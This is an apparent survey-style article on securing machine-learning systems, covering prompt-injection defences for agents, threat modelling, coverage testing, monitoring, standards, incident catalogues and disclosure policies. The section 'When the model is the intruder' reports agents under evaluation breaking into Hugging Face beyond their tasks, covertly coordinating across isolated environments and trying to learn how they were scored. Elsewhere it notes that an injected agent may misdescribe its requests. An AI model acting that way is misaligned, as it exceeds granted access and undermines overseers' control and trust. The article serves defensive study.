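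Developers can also divide the work between two models. A planner writes the list of steps from the owner's request, without seeing any outside text, and a second model reads the mail but cannot choose tools. This works well for "summarise today's mail", because the steps are known in advance, but badly for "do whatever the customer asks, if it is reasonable", because the planner can't write the steps without reading the customer's message.

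Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks obscure this drawback because the user's prompt fully specifies most of their tasks, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions can score well on both security and usefulness. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of task in which the right action depends on what the agent finds, and tested eight defences on it.

None of the eight defences combined strong protection, high usefulness and low delay. Those that restricted the agent's actions could enforce firm limits, but they often made the agent up to three times as expensive to run, or refused so early that it was unusable for complex tasks. Text filters were cheaper but did not reliably stop more sophisticated injections.

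Human approval allows more flexibility but adds delay. For example, the owner could approve every email to a new address. But if he has to approve dozens of requests a day, he may stop reading them, and an agent compromised by prompt injection might describe its request misleadingly.

If an assistant can both read private data and contact strangers, I would limit its actions first and add filters second. An injection that gets past a filter can expose everything the assistant can reach, whereas a limit enforced by ordinary software still holds even when an injection succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest designing systems on the assumption that injections are possible, and OWASP's 2026 advice is similar. A team that needs an agent to act freely on strangers' messages has no easy way to make it safe and may have to give up some of the automation.

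### When the model is the intruder

Kim and colleagues consider attackers outside the system, attackers who use it and attackers with access to its internals, all of whom deliberately target the agent or its users. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, the model library, which was not part of their tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

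A filter for injected instructions would not address this threat, because it can arise without an outsider sending any. Kim and colleagues come closest to covering it with their category of unintended actions, and OWASP had added rogue agents to its list seven months before the break-in. Vassilev and colleagues' advice to treat models as untrusted components also applies, although they were concerned with what malicious people might make a model do.

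Narrow permissions are less reliable when an agent looks for ways around them. The agents created their message board inside a shared software repository, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. A developer therefore has to check what else an agent could do with each permission, and whether agents in separate environments share any service they could use to communicate.

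## What practices do the surveys recommend at each stage of development?

Most of the defences described so far each address one kind of attack. Chen and Babar also recommend practices for each of the five stages of a system's life, so that a team can work on security before anyone attacks. Many of the tools they list come from software quality assurance, where people look for accidental mistakes. Attackers study the checks a team runs, so a tool that is good at finding bugs may still be easy to get past.

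### Problem definition

At this stage, Chen and Babar want the people who specify the system to write down its security requirements too. The most concrete method they describe comes from Wilhjelm and others, who draw a diagram of how data move through the system and go through its parts with a checklist called STRIDE. The name comes from the initials of six threats. Applied to the spam filter that retrains every week, they look like this:

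| Threat | Meaning | Example in the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | The merchant forges a regular customer's address, so staff label his mail as legitimate |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder edits the stored training mail or the token scores |
| Repudiation | Doing something and being able to deny it | An employee labels good mail as spam, and no log shows who did it |
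| Information disclosure | Learning secrets | An outsider works out from the filter's scores whether it trained on a certain price offer |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A dictionary attack makes the filter block ordinary mail |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | A downloaded model file runs a command with the mail server's permissions |

Developers can derive a requirement from each threat. For instance, a spam filter's owner could decide not to deploy a retrained version if it blocks more than 2% of a fixed set of good mail. That limit would have stopped every dictionary attack in the SpamBayes experiments.

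STRIDE predates most research on learned components, and its categories fit some attacks on them poorly. For example, a merchant who sends poisoned mail to a public address under his own name is not impersonating anyone, and he has permission to send mail. A team could interpret "tampering" broadly enough to cover him, but probably only if it already knew about poisoning. This is presumably why Wilhjelm and others used STRIDE together with lists of known attacks on machine learning.

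Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*SecMLOps*, 2026) ran into a similar difficulty when they applied STRIDE to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. They rated 16 parts of the system against the six threats and gave only six of the 96 combinations a high likelihood. They write that the deployed detector faces a high risk from adversarial examples, but in the table they rate only denial of service as highly likely for it. They discuss altered pictures mainly as spoofing of the image source. An engineer who planned defences from the table alone could easily overlook adversarial examples, the detector's best-known weakness.

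Chen and Babar also cite work on requirements for training data. For a system that detects pedestrians at crossings, Gauerhof and others required data that were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Chen and Babar suggest that such precise requirements can help thwart attacks on data and models. The requirements do help with safety, but a training set with a clean-label backdoor could meet all four. The survey gives examples of teams using these methods at this stage, but no comparison with teams that didn't use them.

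### Data management

The people who collect and label data can check the data before training starts. Data validation tests whether new data have the expected form, for example whether every message has a date and one of the permitted labels. A data linter flags likely mistakes in a dataset, as a code linter flags suspicious lines in a program. Hynes and others built a data linter that checks for miscoded values, outliers and packaging errors.

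Chen and Babar write that linting can reduce the chance of a backdoor. This claim is weak because a backdoor does not require a miscoded value or an outlier. The poisoned messages in the SpamBayes experiments were stuffed with words, so a check on message length might have caught them, but an attacker who knew about the check could send more messages and make each one shorter. Chen and Babar are more careful about data validation, writing that it might stop poisoning and adversarial examples but that its effect on backdoors is unknown.

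Controlled labelling has a clearer link to security. If only trained staff can label mail, a stranger can't send spam and mark it as legitimate, which rules out the simplest kind of poisoning. Controlled labelling doesn't prevent poisoning that uses correctly labelled examples.

One study in the survey found that known attack methods produce adversarial examples with recognisable patterns in the model's uncertainty, which a defender could look for. The study then introduced a method designed to avoid those patterns, and its examples got past existing defences more often.

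Zhang and colleagues recommend that teams keep a "golden dataset" of verified clean examples, at least 10% the size of the training data, and compare new data with it. For a filter trained on 10,000 messages, someone would have to check at least 1,000 by hand, which a small business could manage. The dataset would help against poison that harms mail in general, but like the quiz set in Barreno and colleagues' RONI defence, it can't represent a particular order that hasn't arrived yet.

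### Testing a network by its neurons

During construction and deployment, developers test the model. Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run, because a line that no test has reached may hide a bug. This tells them little about a neural network, which runs nearly the same lines for every input. In 2017 a tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage instead. For a set of tests *T* and a threshold *t*,

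coverage(*T*) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (number of neurons)

If 50 test pictures push 600 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold, coverage is 60%, and the testers look for pictures that activate the other 400. They can automate this search with a coverage-guided fuzzer, which changes an existing input at random, keeps the new version if coverage rises, and repeats. The fuzzer also checks a property that should hold, for instance that the network still classifies an advert as an advert when it is slightly brighter. DeepHunter, one of the tools in the survey by Chen and Babar, works this way.

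Researchers have since proposed many other measures. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. "Surprise" measures compare a network's response to a test with its responses to the training data. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and others presented in 2023, uses no thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

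*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that a score based on variance can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. The older measures, which count neurons or sections, can't fall in this way. Yuan and others had proposed updating the variance score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the large values come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments, the order alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

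Even a well-behaved coverage measure might not show whether a network is vulnerable to attack. A change as small as the one that got the advert past the linear picture filter could reverse a network's classification while leaving the same neurons above the threshold, so coverage wouldn't change. A picture of random noise might raise coverage by activating many new neurons without revealing anything an attacker could use.

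Experiments also cast doubt on coverage as a guide to testing. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not help improve robustness. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into small regions, and adversarial examples lie throughout these regions while natural examples are sparse there. A search can therefore find failures in newly covered regions even if coverage did not guide it towards them. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) also cites studies that found no correlation between common coverage measures and robustness, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier doubts about whether coverage is useful for testing networks at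 all.

Chen and Babar list the coverage measures as a practice against attacks on models and don't mention these objections, although two of the papers that raise them appeared more than two years before the first version of Chen and Babar's survey. Coverage may still help to find ordinary faults, but a high score is not evidence that a model will resist an attacker. Kim and colleagues report that one measure, based on the variety of the inputs instead of on the neurons, correlates strongly with fault detection.

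A team that wants evidence of how its model withstands attack should attack the model. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) recommends software for this, including CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for altered inputs, and ML-Doctor and ML Privacy Meter for leaks of training data. These tools run known attacks, so they can miss weaknesses that only an adaptive attack would reveal, but they do measure how the model performs under attack.

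### Comparing libraries and duplicate models

Developers can't easily tell whether a machine-learning library has a bug, because nobody knows in advance exactly what numbers a network should produce. CRADLE, a tool by Pham and others, instead runs the same model on several libraries, such as TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano, and compares the results. If they differ by more than small rounding errors, at least one library is probably wrong, and CRADLE helps locate the fault. LEMON, by Wang and others, also alters the models so that they run more of a library's code. It found 24 new bugs in 20 released versions of four libraries.

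This is good evidence that comparing libraries finds mistakes, some of which an attacker might exploit. But the comparison only reveals flaws that change an answer. Two libraries could both run the malicious code in a model file and still give the same label to a picture. They may also share a faulty component, such as an image reader, and make the same error. Developers therefore still need the component inventories and patches that protect other software.

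Chen and Babar also describe two tools, D2NN and DeepDyve, that check a running network against a second one. They say such checks could protect a model from outside attackers, but this depends on the attack. If an attacker flips a bit in one network's memory, the two outputs will probably differ, and the system can raise an alarm. An adversarial picture may well fool both networks, because such pictures often transfer between models, and an exact duplicate would always make the same mistake as the original.

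### Maintenance

Monitoring a model in use is harder than monitoring a website, since a wrong answer looks like a right one until somebody checks it. Ginart and others built MLDemon to estimate a model's current accuracy when few correct labels are available, and tested it on eight streams of realistic data. SelfChecker, by Xiao and others, raises an alarm when a network's internal layers are inconsistent with its answer.

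Both tools were designed for unreliable models, and an attacker can plan around them. Suppose a drift alarm sounds when the share of mail the filter blocks moves by more than two percentage points in a week. If the merchant's poison raises that share by one point a week, it could go from 40% to 50% in ten weeks without setting off the alarm. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would catch him in the third week, but it would also set off the alarm whenever real spam increased.

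Labelling a random sample of messages helps detect a large rise in errors, but it can miss a targeted attack. If staff check 200 random legitimate messages a week and the filter normally loses 3% of them, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a jump to 10% would stand out. If the merchant wants to block only one order among 5,000 legitimate messages, the sample has a 4% chance of including that order. An attacker who knows about an alarm like SelfChecker's can also account for it when computing the attack, as attackers did with detectors for adversarial pictures.

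Monitoring is still worthwhile because it catches careless attackers and ordinary failures, and its logs help explain incidents. Chen and Babar write that security practices for machine-learning systems are at an early stage.

### Three other ways to organise the advice

McGraw and others, whose list Chen and Babar reprint, start from the risks in a system's design. Their top ten are:

- adversarial examples
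- data poisoning
- manipulation of systems that keep learning
- attacks through transfer learning, in which developers adapt somebody else's model
- data confidentiality
- data trustworthiness
- reproducibility
- overfitting
- the integrity of the encoding that turns raw data into a model's inputs
- the integrity of the output on its way to whatever uses it

Overfitting and poor reproducibility are both quality and security problems. A model that fits its training records too closely makes membership inference easier. When nobody can repeat a training run, it is hard to tell whether a strange model is the result of tampering or chance. Reducing both problems therefore makes an attacker's work harder, which can't be said of raising neuron coverage. Chen and Babar criticize the list for not going deeply into how to design and build a system, which is fair because it names risks without giving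 a plan for addressing them.

Tidjon and Khomh arrange countermeasures in a grid. The six rows are data, software, storage, computer systems, networks and the cloud, and the columns are four actions: harden, detect, isolate and evict. For poisoned data, this means restricting access to the dataset, looking for suspicious examples, quarantining them, and then deleting or cleaning them. The grid usefully includes what to do after an attack has succeeded, which Chen and Babar's stages barely cover. But only the data row contains defences specific to machine learning. The other rows give familiar advice, such as firewalls, patches and narrow access rights, which Tidjon and Khomh took from existing guidance and did not test.

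Kawamoto and colleagues instead list controls for each asset, from data sources to the organisation that runs the finished system. They argue for controls outside the model because no known learning method produces a model that handles every adversarial example correctly. A system can limit who may send inputs, how often they can do so, and how much of the output they see. Kawamoto and colleagues also recommend several layers of control, because some backdoors are practically undetectable and a team may have to clean a suspicious model even when tests find nothing.

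Kawamoto and colleagues mark the controls that researchers have not studied enough. For "sponge" attacks, which waste a model's time and energy, all six controls aimed at the inputs, the model and its outputs have this mark. In practice, developers can use a much simpler control, which is to limit computing time and stop any request that exceeds the limit. Kawamoto and colleagues also describe conflicts between controls. Keeping a system's design secret makes attacks harder but the system less accountable, and some methods for resisting adversarial examples make a model leak more about its training data. They tell developers to set priorities, because nobody can apply every control in their tables.

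### A framework with a case study

*SecMLOps* adds security to MLOps, the practice of automating how teams train, release and monitor models. Zhang and colleagues assign tasks to eight roles, including a business stakeholder who sets policy and a dedicated security engineer. They also describe ten controls for their pedestrian detector, such as encryption, access control, adversarial training, input checks, backup systems and audit logs.

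Unlike the other surveys and frameworks compared here, it also includes an experiment, which used 2,975 street pictures from German cities to train a pedestrian detector and 500 more to test it. The protected version combined four techniques: mixing patches from different training pictures, stopping training early, adversarial training, and distillation from one model to another. The table gives the average share of reasonably visible pedestrians that each version missed.

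| Attack | No defence | Four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning, affecting 10% of labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and fast gradient sign method | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

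The large improvement is evidence for the four training techniques but little evidence for the framework, because the experiment did not test whether the roles, access rules or logs stop anyone. Zhang and colleagues count patch mixing and early stopping as forms of "input validation and sanitisation", though neither technique inspects an input. In some tests, early stopping and adversarial training did at least as well as all four techniques together. The experiment also used standard attacks on the finished models, so an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably do more damage.

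How much the protection reduces performance is also uncertain. The table shows a performance loss of 1.5 percentage points when nobody attacks. In another experiment, with slightly different settings, the miss rate rose from 11.3% to 16.35%, and to 23.65% with stronger adversarial training. The average time per picture rose from 39 to 47 milliseconds, and a car at 45 miles per hour travels 16 centimetres in those extra 8 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that their settings suit pedestrian detection and could be counterproductive elsewhere.

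### What official guidance requires

The most detailed official text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to publish or endorse it. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on the British government's voluntary code of practice and on joint guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA. ETSI cites those 2023 guidelines for seven of its 13 principles. An earlier version from April 2025 already had the 13 principles. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, these expand to 72 principles that an organisation can track.

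ETSI cites the first edition of the NIST taxonomy under the principle on evaluating threats, though the taxonomy doesn't set out what a team must do at each stage.

ETSI distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should") and names who is responsible. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator puts it into service, and a data custodian controls the data. The owner of the spam filter might have all three roles. The table compares the ETSI standard with three of the academic sources, and a dash means the source has no comparable practice.

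| Practice | Chen and Babar | Kawamoto and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats | STRIDE | Repeated risk assessments | STRIDE | Required |
| Check the data | Validation, linters, controlled labelling | Checks on sources and datasets | Origin records, clean reference set | Required, with records of where public data came from |
| Test before release | Coverage, fuzzing, library comparison | Known attacks | Known attacks, with a pass mark | Required, with no method named |
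| Monitor in use | Accuracy estimates, internal alarms | Behaviour and resource use | Drift, confidence, logs | Logging required, analysis recommended |
| Limit access | — | Limits on users and queries | Access by role | Required |
| Recover from an attack | — | Return to an earlier model or retrain | Return to an earlier model | Recovery plan required |
| Publish a way to report flaws | — | — | — | Required |
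| Delete data and models at the end | — | — | — | Required |

All four sources recommend threat analysis, data checks, testing and monitoring. Access limits and recovery plans are nearly as common, and Tidjon and Khomh include both. Only the academic literature recommends neuron coverage, data linters and comparisons between libraries. ETSI probably leaves them out because a standard for every kind of AI system can't depend on particular tools. Given the evidence on coverage, the omission does little harm. ETSI's guidance does recommend monitoring a model's internal states, which is the idea behind SelfChecker.

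The requirements that appear only in the ETSI standard are mostly organisational. For example, an owner who retires a filter must securely delete the relevant data, whereas Chen and Babar's lifecycle ends with maintenance. Otherwise, a thief could still use an old copy of the training mail. ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, and recommends recording the address and date of every web page used for training. These records let a developer check later whether a page found to be poisoned was in the data, though they don't prevent poisoning.

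ETSI's hardest requirement is that developers and operators ensure their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". It doesn't specify how much resistance is enough, and it acknowledges elsewhere that some higher risk will remain despite the controls. Zhang and colleagues require a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under specified attacks. If performance means the share of pedestrians detected, their unprotected detector would fail under the fast gradient sign method, keeping about 71%, and the protected one would pass easily. But this single-step attack is weak, so a company could meet the 80% rule and still have a model that a determined attacker can fool.

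## How often do these attacks happen, and do organisations prepare for them?

Nobody knows how often attackers target machine-learning systems. Researchers have collected recorded cases, asked practitioners what they have seen, and read companies' rules for reporting flaws, but each kind of evidence has large gaps.

### Eighty-nine scenarios

Tidjon and Khomh collected 89 attack scenarios that they describe as real-world. Fifteen came from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and 60 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The rest came from research papers, which Tidjon and Khomh number at 13 in one place and 14 in another, though only 14 brings the total to 89.

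Calling these attacks "real-world" is generous, because the papers describe attacks that researchers carried out themselves, and in at least three of the ATLAS cases the attackers were researchers or a company's own testers. In one, Microsoft's security staff attacked Microsoft's Azure service. Tidjon and Khomh found the 60 incidents by searching the database for the word "attack". Only 13 of the results mentioned a recognisable attack technique, and merging similar records left eight.

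Even those eight are a mixed group. In one, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice for a $35 million bank theft, using machine learning to deceive people rather than attacking a machine-learning system. In another, poachers got past a park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos. A third, the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, is hard to see as an attack on a learned model.

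The detailed analysis therefore covers 37 cases, not 89. Tidjon and Khomh broke each case down into tactics, the steps of an attack as ATLAS defines them. "Attack staging", which means preparing things such as altered inputs or a substitute model, appeared in 30 cases. "Impact", the damage itself, appeared in 21, and "resource development", such as acquiring tools or accounts, in 15. All 14 research papers include staging, as expected of papers about how to construct attacks. Of the other 23 cases, 16 include it.

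They also name testing, inference, training and data collection as the most targeted stages of a system's life. To rank them, they read the descriptions of the 12 tactics that ATLAS then had and marked which stages each could affect. Testing and inference ranked highest, with 11 tactics each. The ranking is useful for planning because it shows where known tactics could be used, but it is not evidence of which stages have been attacked.

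### What ATLAS contains

MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, maintains the ATLAS catalogue with help from companies. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used list of methods for breaking into ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the goals an attacker has at each step. Its case studies show how attackers or researchers combined the techniques. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, two tactics are specific to AI. One is staging, and the other is gaining access to a model, which may mean anything from sending queries to holding its parameters.

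The catalogue has grown quickly. The version that Tidjon and Khomh used had 15 case studies and 30 techniques. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies and 66 techniques for September 2025, and LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists 42 case studies and 84 techniques for a later version. The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques, or 170 counting sub-techniques, under 16 tactics. The training organisation EC-Council puts the current number of case studies at 57.

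EC-Council describes all 57 cases as real-world, which readers may take to mean crimes, but the catalogue also includes demonstrations by researchers. Since September 2025, MITRE has made the difference easier to see by giving each technique a maturity label. The lowest label, "feasible", means that somebody has shown the technique to work in a research setting. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, mentions a filter based on these labels. A security team that wants to know what attackers have really done should apply this filter before counting.

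### A chatbot, a mail filter and a warning

The best-known case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tay learned from its conversations as they took place. Users sent it harmful messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful messages too. Tay is one of the few cases in which Tidjon and Khomh found no staging step. The attackers did not have to compute anything, because Tay used messages from the public as training data.

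The second case involves a spam filter from the security company Proofpoint, which wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it checked. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to work out how to write messages that would score well. In 2020 the flaw received a public identifier, CVE-2019-20634, like other software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint could prevent this particular attack by hiding the scores from outsiders.

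In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a much broader warning about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a neural network. CERT/CC warned that anyone who can influence the data such a classifier receives may be able to force it to give a wrong answer. Because the weakness is in a whole way of building software, a team can't fix it by installing a patch, as it could for a flaw in a single program such as curl.

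Better-documented cases have followed in 2025 and 2026, including the mass copying of Anthropic's Claude models and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *MITRE Corporation*, an online profile of the organisation, lists two more that ATLAS added early in 2026. One concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent, and MITRE's investigation of it identified seven new techniques. The other is SesameOp, malware that received its commands through OpenAI's developer service. The attackers used the service to relay commands and did not target its model, so even a careful catalogue of "AI attacks" covers several kinds of incident.

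### Why the counts give no rate

Calculating an attack rate requires the number of attacks in a given period and the number of systems exposed to them. Incident collections contain neither number. Piao and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports and public submissions, so it favours events that make news. A company may quietly fix a security flaw, or never discover that anyone exploited it.

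An attack can easily go unrecorded. Suppose the merchant who poisons his rival's spam filter gets one large order sent to the spam folder. The rival sees an ordinary quiet week, and the customer assumes the rival was not interested, so neither knows of an attack to report to a database.

Growth in the number of cases is just as hard to interpret. ATLAS grew from 15 case studies to 57 in about four years, and attacks may well have become more common over that time. But there were also many more AI systems to attack, and MITRE was working with companies to collect more cases, so the list could have grown this much even if the risk to each system had fallen.

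### What practitioners reported

Surveys can uncover incidents that never became public. The first well-known survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), is now mainly of historical interest. For it, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed a developer of machine-learning models and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In small organisations, these could be the same person. Most of the organisations were large, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, health care or security, where one would expect more caution than average.

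The 28 organisations surveyed had done very little to prepare. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, but its table supports 22 of 25.) Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried more about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

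When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt most, poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model stealing with six. Adversarial examples, the main subject of research at the time, got two. The votes add up to 29, although each organisation had only one. Tay may explain some of the fear of poisoning, since a financial company mentioned it by name. Nobody chose the supply chain or flaws in software libraries. Many security analysts assumed that libraries such as TensorFlow were already safe against attacks on models, and a customer of a cloud service expected the provider to protect against them. That trust was misplaced, given the malicious model files that researchers have since found on Hugging Face.

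Kumar and colleagues also asked for a searchable catalogue of attacks, modelled on ATT&CK, and ATLAS now fills that gap.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked a larger group more directly about incidents. 139 people completed their anonymous 32-question questionnaire. Participants estimated their risk for the next 12 months, rated several attacks after reading short descriptions, and said whether anyone had ever circumvented one of their AI systems.

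Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, answered yes to the last question. This figure is easy to quote as the share who had suffered an attack on machine learning, but their descriptions do not support that:

| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
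| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described something recognisable as an attack on machine learning. Two of the three evasion cases involved driverless vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job applicants sent spam to improve their chances. Of the two poisoning reports, one was vague. In the other, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation, and some delayed or sabotaged the work. Few research papers consider this kind of attacker, who needs no technical skill and already has access to the labels.

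The 3.6% is a share of people, not systems, and the question did not specify a period, so it is not an attack rate either. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for users of a tool that tests models against attacks, so people interested in the subject were probably over-represented. On the other hand, participants could report only what they had noticed.

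About half the participants (49.6%) thought an attack in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Those who dismissed poisoning most commonly said that no outsider could reach the training data. That may be true of a hospital that collects its own data, but keeping outsiders out would not have stopped the resentful labellers. To check whether participants were answering carefully, Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Participants overall rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still very concerned about it, which suggests that ratings of concern partly measure general unease.

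Organisations had more protective measures in place if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected an attack, or had used models in production for longer. A company with better monitoring would also notice more incidents, so the survey can't establish that companies prepare only after something goes wrong.

Kakkad and colleagues' comparison of industry and academia appeared in February 2026, but they recruited some of the 12 professionals who took part at a conference in 2023. Five of the 12 had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

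Kakkad and colleagues report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The evidence for this is weak. According to the printed questionnaire, they measured concern by asking whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". Someone could agree strongly without ever having thought about security.

The academic half of the study cannot be compared directly, because its 15 students answered different questions. They tried two security exercises, and 12 solved the first, which required them to train a small model. Nobody solved the second, which required them to poison a chatbot's training data so that it would mistake one biscuit for another product. Each exercise had a 15-minute limit, so this result shows little about how hard poisoning would be for an attacker with more time. It does suggest that the students had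 little practice with attacks on models, even though they were keen on security and most had done security exercises before. Only one had learned about such attacks from earlier exercises.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that practitioners' awareness of ML security is still generally low, partly because universities teach little about it. At least one of those studies dates from 2021. Practitioners may well know more now that chatbots and agents have made prompt injection a common topic, but these surveys are too old or too small to show it.

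### Where to report a flaw

Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, from makers of large models to sellers of data-science software. Companies use these policies to tell outside researchers how to report a security flaw, which flaws they want to hear about, and sometimes what they will pay.

The researchers found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 36% of the companies, while 40% ran programmes that pay for valid reports. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems anywhere in their policies. Among the makers of large models, 48% mentioned such problems and only 8% lacked a channel.

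A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. The coding tool Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, yet the company fixed one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. The 18% therefore measures how clearly companies explain their policies, and probably underestimates how many would act on a report. The 36% is more worrying, because a researcher who finds a serious flaw in one of those products has no obvious way to tell the company.

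The companies that mentioned AI differed in how they treated each problem. The table shows how often their policies placed each one in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
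| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. Companies accept reports of problems that break a familiar security rule or threaten their own property, and tend to refuse reports of problems that arise from how a language model works. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. The CERT/CC warning presented the same difficulty, since a reporting system designed around patches is poorly suited to a weakness that has no patch.

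A company that refuses to pay for jailbreaks may still address them. Anthropic ran a programme specifically for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, and eight companies had a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems. Of the 13 programmes that priced AI flaws separately, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving the companies in their sample, and with papers from leading security conferences. Over half the papers were about attacks on models, such as adversarial examples, poisoning and extraction, and the policies had a similar technical focus. Among the incidents, by contrast, discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. Model theft and adversarial examples, which received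 much attention from several large companies, accounted for less than 10%.

The comparison can't show that researchers and companies are working on the wrong problems, though they could be. The incident database records harm of every kind, including cases where nobody attacked the system, such as a chatbot inventing a fact. Newspapers are also much less likely to report a stolen model than an offensive answer. The comparison does show that a company that handles only security reports will miss most of the public's complaints about AI.

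The policies also came late. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Both may have accepted these reports earlier under their general rules.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raised the possibility in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that researchers are studying the wrong attackers if practitioners seldom see the attacks they study. They wanted security papers to start from what attackers do to real systems, and gave the example of spammers who deliberately misspell words that a filter associates with spam.

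Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group that included people from universities and companies, made the fullest case for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They then examined the commercial phishing detector whose uncertain cases included pages with cropped or blurred images. The detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone, according to their 2023 presentation. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

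*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the same 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector. That is an overstatement, because the detector had marked them as uncertain and passed them to human experts. ATLAS also has a case study of evasive pages found in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, classifies the case as an incident and lists the attacker as unknown.

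A second argument is that the systems around the models also protect against attacks. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which mix learned models with other methods. The first layers block large-scale activity, such as an attacker's repeated test queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. Spammers don't see the result immediately, so they can't easily tell which layer stopped them or what to change. An attack that beats the neural network in a laboratory would overcome only one part of this system.

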